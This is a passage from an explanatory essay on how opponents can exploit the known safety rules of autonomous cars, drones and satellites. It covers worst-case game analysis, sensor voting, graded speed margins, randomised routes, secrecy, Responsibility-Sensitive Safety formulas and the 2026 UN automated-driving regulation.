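In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to err on the side of caution by aiming for values slightly below the true ones. They tested it in a game where one aircraft chases another, starting only from states in which the exact solution shows that the second aircraft can escape. With three state variables, the aircraft using the network was hit in 0.4% of runs against a learned adversary, compared with 4.0% for an earlier network. With six variables describing the same game, the rates were 7.8% and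 9.8%. An exact solution would have prevented all these collisions, so even a cautious network doesn't provide the guarantee of the method it approximates. ConDR also covers only safety. In a reach-avoid game, the same caution would make the network treat some winnable states as lost.

### What the designer has to assume

The guarantee holds only for opponents within the limits the designer assumed. If the blocker in the two-door game can move at 1.5 metres per second instead of 1, it covers a door in 2 seconds, and the faster robot's direct run works only from within 4 metres. Two blockers, one at each door, can keep out a robot of any speed.

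Givens and colleagues tested the network with the pursuer faster than assumed and the other aircraft slower by the same percentage. The collision rate stayed about the same until the speed error roughly matched the safety margin used in training, and then rose. A margin of 0.05, for example, protected against an error of about 5%. Larger margins protected against larger errors but made the network less accurate.

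Extra opponents are harder to account for because each adds state variables. Bansal and colleagues describe a shortcut for a team defending an area from several intruders. It solves the game for each pair of one defender and one intruder, then assigns as many defenders as possible to intruders they are certain to stop. This gives an upper limit on how many intruders can get through. Pairwise solutions give no such guarantee for an autonomous system facing several opponents, as the example with two blockers shows.

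### When planning for the worst makes a system timid

Assuming a very fast opponent as a precaution can make the robot give up too soon. If it assumes that the blocker can move at 2 metres per second, it calculates that a direct run will succeed only from within 3 metres. From 5 metres away, it may give up on a door it could easily have reached before an ordinary pedestrian. Even if the robot is in a losing state, it should usually keep trying within its safety constraints, because most people in its way aren't opponents and many opponents make mistakes.

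The way a filter checks for safety can also make a robot too cautious to finish its task. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared three filters in a simulated hallway with a safe pocket at the side. An obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through it repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. Two filters checked whether the robot could retreat to the pocket now or a moment later. Both kept the robot safe, but it retreated whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. The third filter, gatekeeper, looked for the longest time the robot could follow its planner before it had to switch to its backup manoeuvre. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket while the obstacle passed and then reached the goal.

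Gatekeeper succeeded because the obstacle moved predictably. An opponent twice as fast as the robot could wait for it to leave the pocket and then chase it down. Against such an opponent, staying in the pocket might be the right decision.

An opponent can also exploit a system's caution. Hui, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance*, calculate when a satellite must start to evade a neighbour whose intentions it doesn't know. The satellite starts evading when it reaches the edge of the states from which the neighbour could force a collision. This is the last moment at which safety is certain, but the calculation treats propellant as secondary. A neighbour that knew where this edge was could drain the satellite's propellant through repeated approaches, as described earlier, without ever making a collision unavoidable.

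Worst-case safety doesn't always reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) disputes the common view that it does, and proves that a robot trained with a sufficiently permissive filter can eventually do its task as well as safety allows. A filter that blocks only actions leading to unavoidable failure doesn't limit such a robot, since no safe strategy would use those actions. But the robot may still be unable to finish its task against an opponent. If the blocker can cover both doors in time, no safe policy will get the robot inside.

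## Design choices that make a known safety rule harder to exploit

A full proof of progress takes too much computation for most systems, so designers also need less demanding ways to make a known rule less useful to an opponent. Cryptographers have dealt with informed opponents for much longer than designers of autonomous systems have. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for designing military ciphers. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

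The assumption fits safety rules even better than ciphers, because an enemy has to capture or steal a cipher machine, while anyone can learn when a robotaxi stops by walking in front of a few. The remedy used for ciphers is harder to apply to safety rules. A cipher can stay secure after its design is known because its users also have a key, a short secret that they can change at any time, and a rule to stay 2 metres away from people has no equivalent. The designer could change the distance, but an opponent could soon measure it again, and someone who only wants the car to stop doesn't need the exact number.

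Some parts of an autonomous system can rely on a secret that works like a key. A radio message can carry a signature that only the genuine sender can produce, and a random choice stays secret until the system makes it. Where no such secret is available, the designer has to make triggering the rule less rewarding for an adversary.

### Making triggers harder to fake

A drone signs a position report by using a private key to compute a code from its position and the time. Receivers check the code with the matching public key, so they can reject a report that someone has invented or altered. The time lets them reject genuine reports that someone has recorded and replayed. A dishonest member of the group can still sign a false report.

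The designer also has to decide how a drone responds to an unsigned report. If the drone ignores the report, it may collide with a genuine neighbour whose older equipment can't sign reports. If it moves away as a precaution, an attacker can still make it move by leaving out the signature.

Comparing sensors involves a similar choice. Suppose each of a car's sensors independently misses one real obstacle in 1,000:

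| When the car brakes | Sensors an attacker must fool to fake an obstacle | Real obstacles the car misses |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects an obstacle | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Both of two sensors detect it | 2 | About 1 in 500 |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | 2 | About 1 in 330,000 |

Requiring two sensors to agree makes phantom obstacles harder to create, but the car then misses about 2,000 times as many real ones, which puts pedestrians at risk. Adding a third sensor raises the price of the car but avoids most of this problem. In practice, sensor failures aren't independent, since fog can affect a camera and a laser scanner at once. Yeke and colleagues also warn that attackers could send false positions while altering what a camera detects.

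Plausibility checks that compare many reports can detect small, constant shifts in position as well as impossible jumps. Suppose a drone's radar also measures its neighbour's position, and the measurement normally differs from the neighbour's report by about 2 metres in a random direction. A false shift of 1 metre can't be detected from a single report. But the average of 36 differences normally varies by only 2/√36, or 0.33 metres, so a constant shift of 1 metre is detectable. Detection takes longer if the errors persist from one report to the next, as satellite-navigation errors often do. This helps against attacks that need many consistent false reports, but one report was enough to herd a drone using ORCA.

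Yeke and colleagues describe recovery systems that stop trusting a robot's sensors when a detector raises an alarm, and they note that false alarms can start a recovery when nothing is wrong. An opponent might trigger a false alarm deliberately. A drone should therefore check a mildly suspicious message and save drastic responses for stronger evidence.

Automated cars have to respond to some triggers that are very easy to fake. GlobalAutoRegs lists an April 2026 UK proposal for guidance on how these cars should respond to police and other road-safety agents. The agents may give instructions through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs, and anyone can buy a siren. The proposal also lets manufacturers rely on remote intervention, which would give a person a chance to check whether an instruction is genuine. But the check takes time, even when a real officer is waiting for the car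 to respond.

### Graded responses

A hard threshold lets an opponent cause a large loss with a small change. In Apollo's lane-width rule, moving a box by a few centimetres can turn "go" into a permanent stop. Wan and colleagues suggested making the margin depend on speed, and a simple version shows what this would achieve. Let c be the clearance on each side of the car, and set

maximum speed = (c − 0.1 m) / 0.05 s

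With 60 centimetres of clearance on each side, the car may drive at 10 metres per second. A box at each edge of a 2.7-metre lane leaves 29.5 centimetres on each side, and the car may then drive at 3.9 metres per second. Moving both boxes 5 centimetres closer now slows the car by 1 metre per second instead of stopping it. If the narrow stretch is 20 metres long, the boxes delay each car by about three seconds.

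The car still stops if the clearance falls to 10 centimetres, but the attacker would have to push the boxes a total of 39 centimetres into the lane to cause that. The boxes would then be in every driver's way, and somebody would probably move them.

Smaller margins also carry some risk, since a child might be standing behind one of the boxes. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 3.2 metres to stop from 3.9 metres per second, compared with 13.3 metres from 10 metres per second. Slowing down therefore removes much of the added risk, but pedestrians bear the rest. The sudden stop that the graded rule replaces puts other people at risk, because the driver behind may not react in time. Wan and colleagues consider such stops especially dangerous on motorway exit ramps.

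An opponent can still accumulate small delays by narrowing a whole street. Travelling 500 metres takes 78 seconds longer at 3.9 metres per second than at 10. But narrowing the whole street takes far more boxes, so each minute of delay requires more work.

### More than one way out

If a system has only one fallback, an opponent needs to plan for only that one. Suppose a robotaxi's only response to a blocked street is to wait, which delays it by 30 minutes. If it can also reverse out and take another street, blocking the front delays it by only 6 minutes. To cause the full 30-minute delay, the opponent has to block the rear as well.

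The man in Denver did this alone, using cones. Remote staff could clear the way by checking the cameras and then letting the car push a cone aside at walking pace. The UK proposal would also let manufacturers allow a road-safety agent to drive the car, which could free it when the software can't. But every extra way out creates an opportunity for misuse. Reversing puts people behind the car at some risk, and a car that an officer can drive away may tempt a thief to pose as one.

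Limiting how often an opponent can trigger a fallback is hard. Two parked bicycles defeated Apollo's time limit at stop signs. A timer based on the car's progress would be more reliable. Whatever is in the way, the car could look for another route after a minute without moving and call remote staff after three.

A limit on repeated responses must not apply to the safety constraint itself. The tenth person to step in front of a car is as vulnerable as the first, so the car has to brake every time. A satellite that stopped responding after five false alarms would be defenceless if the sixth alarm were real. The limit can change the response that follows. After several alarms, the satellite's operator could ask for a second measurement before the next manoeuvre, and a robotaxi could leave the street. An opponent who wants robotaxis to avoid that street would still succeed, and the residents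 there would lose the service.

### Randomising the rule

In a Stackelberg game, the leader can commit to probabilities instead of a fixed action, so the opponent may know the probabilities but not what the leader will do on a given day. Researchers developed security games, a type of Stackelberg game, for problems such as scheduling guards who can't protect every place at once.

Suppose a delivery van can take route A, which normally takes 10 minutes, or route B, which takes 12. An opponent can block one route a day and must choose before the van sets off. A blockage costs the van 30 minutes on A but only 20 on B, because B has more side streets:

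| | Opponent blocks A | Opponent blocks B | Nobody blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Van takes A** | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| **Van takes B** | 12 minutes | 32 minutes | 12 minutes |

A van that always takes A needs 40 minutes against an informed opponent, and one that always takes B needs 32. The van can do better by choosing at random, taking A with probability p. Blocking A then delays it by an average of 30p minutes, and blocking B by 20(1 − p). These delays are equal when p = 0.4, so the opponent gains nothing by favouring either route. The van's average time is then 23.2 minutes, the lowest it can guarantee. It takes A, the faster route, less than half the time because a blockage there causes a longer delay.

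On days without an opponent, randomising raises the average journey from 10 minutes to 11.2, but it cuts exploitability from 30 minutes to 12. The van makes a new random choice each day, so publishing the probabilities doesn't weaken the defence as long as the opponent can't learn that day's choice in time to act on it. If they can watch the van leave and reach either route before it does, the average journey takes 35.2 minutes, and the van should take B every day.

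Randomising when a system stops usually doesn't make its safety rule harder to exploit. Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 metres from people, and its designer has it stop at a random distance between 2 and 4 metres. A person can still stop it every time by standing 1.9 metres in front of it. To prevent this, the robot would sometimes have to keep going when a person is too close, which the safety constraint forbids. More generally, an opponent can ignore the randomness if one action triggers the cautious response under every version of the rule.

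The random rule may even be worse than the fixed one. Because the designer can only increase the stopping distance, the robot stops 3 metres away on average instead of 2, so it is easier to block. Ordinary people will also find it harder to anticipate where the robot will stop.

Random thresholds might still help against an opponent who needs precision. A satellite that sometimes reacts early would be harder for a neighbour to steer, though the early manoeuvres would use more propellant. Randomness can also help when nobody is hostile. Yeke and colleagues mention "livelock", in which two robots keep moving the same way and blocking each other. If each robot chose left or right at random, the chance that they would still be blocking each other after five attempts would be only about 3%. Randomness therefore works best for choices in which every option is safe, such as which route to take,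 when to leave or which side to pass on.

### What to keep secret

Keeping the software secret makes some attacks harder to prepare. The tools used to search for roadside objects and false drone positions both relied on detailed knowledge of the software, and an attacker without it would need more trial and error. However, the activists with traffic cones needed no knowledge of the code.

Regulators need to know how the car makes decisions. The UN's new regulation for automated driving requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, adds that manufacturers must supply information for interpreting the recorded driving data. Manufacturers can give regulators this information without making it public, since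 regulators can keep documents confidential.

Secrecy is harder for a manufacturer to maintain in court. Past judgments clarify the standard of reasonable care, and a court can't easily judge whether a car was careful without knowing what it assumed about other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, engineers at the driving-technology company Mobileye, made a related argument for safety models that people can inspect. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), they write that if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, "we need to know the reason".

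Other road users have the greatest need to predict what an automated car will do, but information given to them can't be kept confidential. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would put special lamps on the front and rear of a car to show that automated driving is active. The stated benefits are better social acceptance and help with traffic management and enforcement. The lamps would also let aggressive road users identify the cars most likely to give way.

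Secrecy works best for details that are easy to change. If an opponent learns a van's route for tomorrow, the operator can choose another, but changing a whole fleet's stopping distance would require new tests. Publishing the general rule also lets outsiders find flaws in it. Yeke and colleagues made their code public and sent their findings to ten companies and agencies, including Amazon's drone-delivery unit and the US Federal Aviation Administration.

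### Recording and liability

Some exploits need a response from outside the machine. A car that brakes for a person standing in the road is doing the right thing, and better software would have to brake too. The operator can record who was there and seek compensation afterwards, which avoids the problems of having the car threaten or punish people.

The draft UN regulation requires a data recorder with protection against tampering. An amendment proposed in May 2026 would have it record images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This would probably capture someone who steps in front of the car, but not someone who put out two boxes ten minutes earlier. If only crashes count as events, a car that stops safely and stays there may save no images.

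Saving a longer recording whenever a car gets stuck would help identify the culprit. It would also record more innocent passers-by, so the deterrent would reduce the public's privacy. The recording is of little use if the law doesn't treat the obstruction as an offence, and it won't deter people who want publicity or can't be traced, such as whoever sends a false radio signal.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

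Liability requires a way to decide who is at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty of reasonable care into formulas. Its five rules are don't hit a car from behind, don't cut in recklessly, remember that right of way is "given, not taken", be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

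RSS is meant to guarantee that a car following its rules will never cause a collision, and that there will be no collisions if everyone follows them. It doesn't guarantee that a car will never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing to ensure that it won't be hit. The only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked.

For a car behind another in the same lane, the safe distance is

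d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the formula assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_max.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 44.1 while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 29.35 metres. If the designer assumed no limit on the front car's braking, the safe distance would rise to 54.35 metres, the same as for a stationary car in front. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same point about a car that had to guarantee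 it would never hit the one in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers because they determine how safe the public is and how well traffic flows.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the proof for this case with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. But the proof depends on other people's behaviour. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that all traffic participants have to respect the principles, including the one against reckless cut-ins. In the example above, an opponent whose car can brake at 10 metres per second squared stops in 20 metres instead of 25, which leaves the rear car 5 metres short of the space it needs in the worst case that RSS allows for. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle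 Validation* (2019) gives a simulated example in which the car behaved properly under RSS at every step and still hit a pedestrian.

### Forcing an RSS car to brake

An opponent can easily use RSS to make a car brake, most simply by driving in front of it and slowing down. RSS limits how hard the front car may brake but doesn't require a reason for braking, so braking at up to b_max is always proper in the single-lane case. If the opponent stops, the car behind must also stop and may not start again until the distance is safe.

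An opponent can also exploit the RSS car's caution by cutting in closely. The opponent breaks the rules by doing this, but the RSS car still has to avoid a collision if it can and get back to a safe distance. If the opponent cuts in 15 metres ahead and continues at 20 metres per second, the RSS car has to fall back by about another 14 metres, so a single cut-in delays it by only 0.7 seconds.

Pedestrians can stop the car for much longer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues specify that if people without priority step into the road at a safe distance, cars must brake and let them pass. With the numbers above, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 17.35 metres to stop. Someone who steps out 18 metres ahead can make it stop and keep it there by staying in the road. If the same person steps out at 10 metres and the car hits them, the car isn't responsible under RSS.

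RSS assigns responsibility for collisions but not for delays. If the car stops in time, nobody is to blame under the formulas. A similar rule for obstruction would have to define when a person has blocked a car without a good reason, which is much harder to express as a distance.

RSS makes a car less timid by letting it pull out of a side road even if a car on the main road has to slow down, provided that the other car can stop in time. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes this as permission to drive assertively combined with an obligation not to drive aggressively. An overcautious car might wait for a gap so large that nobody has to react, and drivers who noticed this could keep it waiting.

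### Should safety ever give way to progress?

Some people hold that a machine must never put a person at greater risk to finish its task. The person in the road hasn't agreed to the risk, and may be a child or someone who has fallen. Software will also sometimes mistake an innocent person for an opponent. By comparison, most of the exploits described so far cause delays or financial losses, which a company can recover from.

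Others reply that always yielding is also dangerous. Wan and colleagues point out that a stopped car can force others into the oncoming lane, and that an attacker could block the road outside a fire station. Passengers may be trapped while someone attacks the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that overly defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic.

By a rough calculation, a car should brake even when the person it detects is probably a phantom. Suppose a sudden stop causes a rear-end crash once in 10,000 times, and hitting a person is 100 times as bad as that crash. Stopping is then better whenever the chance that a person is there exceeds one in a million. Few cars could be certain enough that an object was a phantom to justify not stopping.

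Once the car has stopped, the balance of risks can change, because staying put keeps endangering passengers and other drivers while the car has more time to check what is in front of it. If the way is clear, moving off at walking pace adds very little risk. If a person is still there, the car should stay or back away. The strongest objections to unconditional yielding therefore justify improving what the car does after it stops, but not driving at someone.

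The UN rules address both safety and traffic flow. Sidley quotes the draft as requiring that an automated car's driving "shall not cause a collision", which resembles the promise of RSS. A companion regulation also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. UK guidance proposed in April 2026 clarifies that a car may still join a motorway or slow for traffic lights even though others have to adapt, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The prohibition on disruption is a limited requirement to make progress, since a car that stops forever for two boxes beside the road would presumably violate it.

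### Do the new rules require tests against opponents?

The UN adopted the global regulation on self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). It relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in use. Minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs contrast this approach with strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers must test on tracks, on real roads and in simulation, but Sidley's summary mentions no required test against outsiders who deliberately trigger a safety rule.

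China is preparing mandatory national standards based on the regulation. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will strengthen user training and information to prevent "misuse and abuse". These measures should help with owners who sleep at the wheel but won't stop a stranger from standing in front of the car.

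The UN has a separate regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, but someone who puts a box beside the road hasn't hacked the vehicle. Deliberate obstruction could therefore be covered by neither the safety rules nor the security rules, leaving no engineering team responsible for testing it.

Regulators could use the safety case to close this gap without a new regulation. Manufacturers already have to identify hazards and describe the conditions in which the car will operate, including other road users. A regulator could ask them to treat a person who knows the car's rules as one of those hazards. Manufacturers would then test how exploitable the car is and report the result, along with any collisions and the car's recovery time. Testing could continue through monitoring after launch if manufacturers also have to report long stops in which nobody was hurt.
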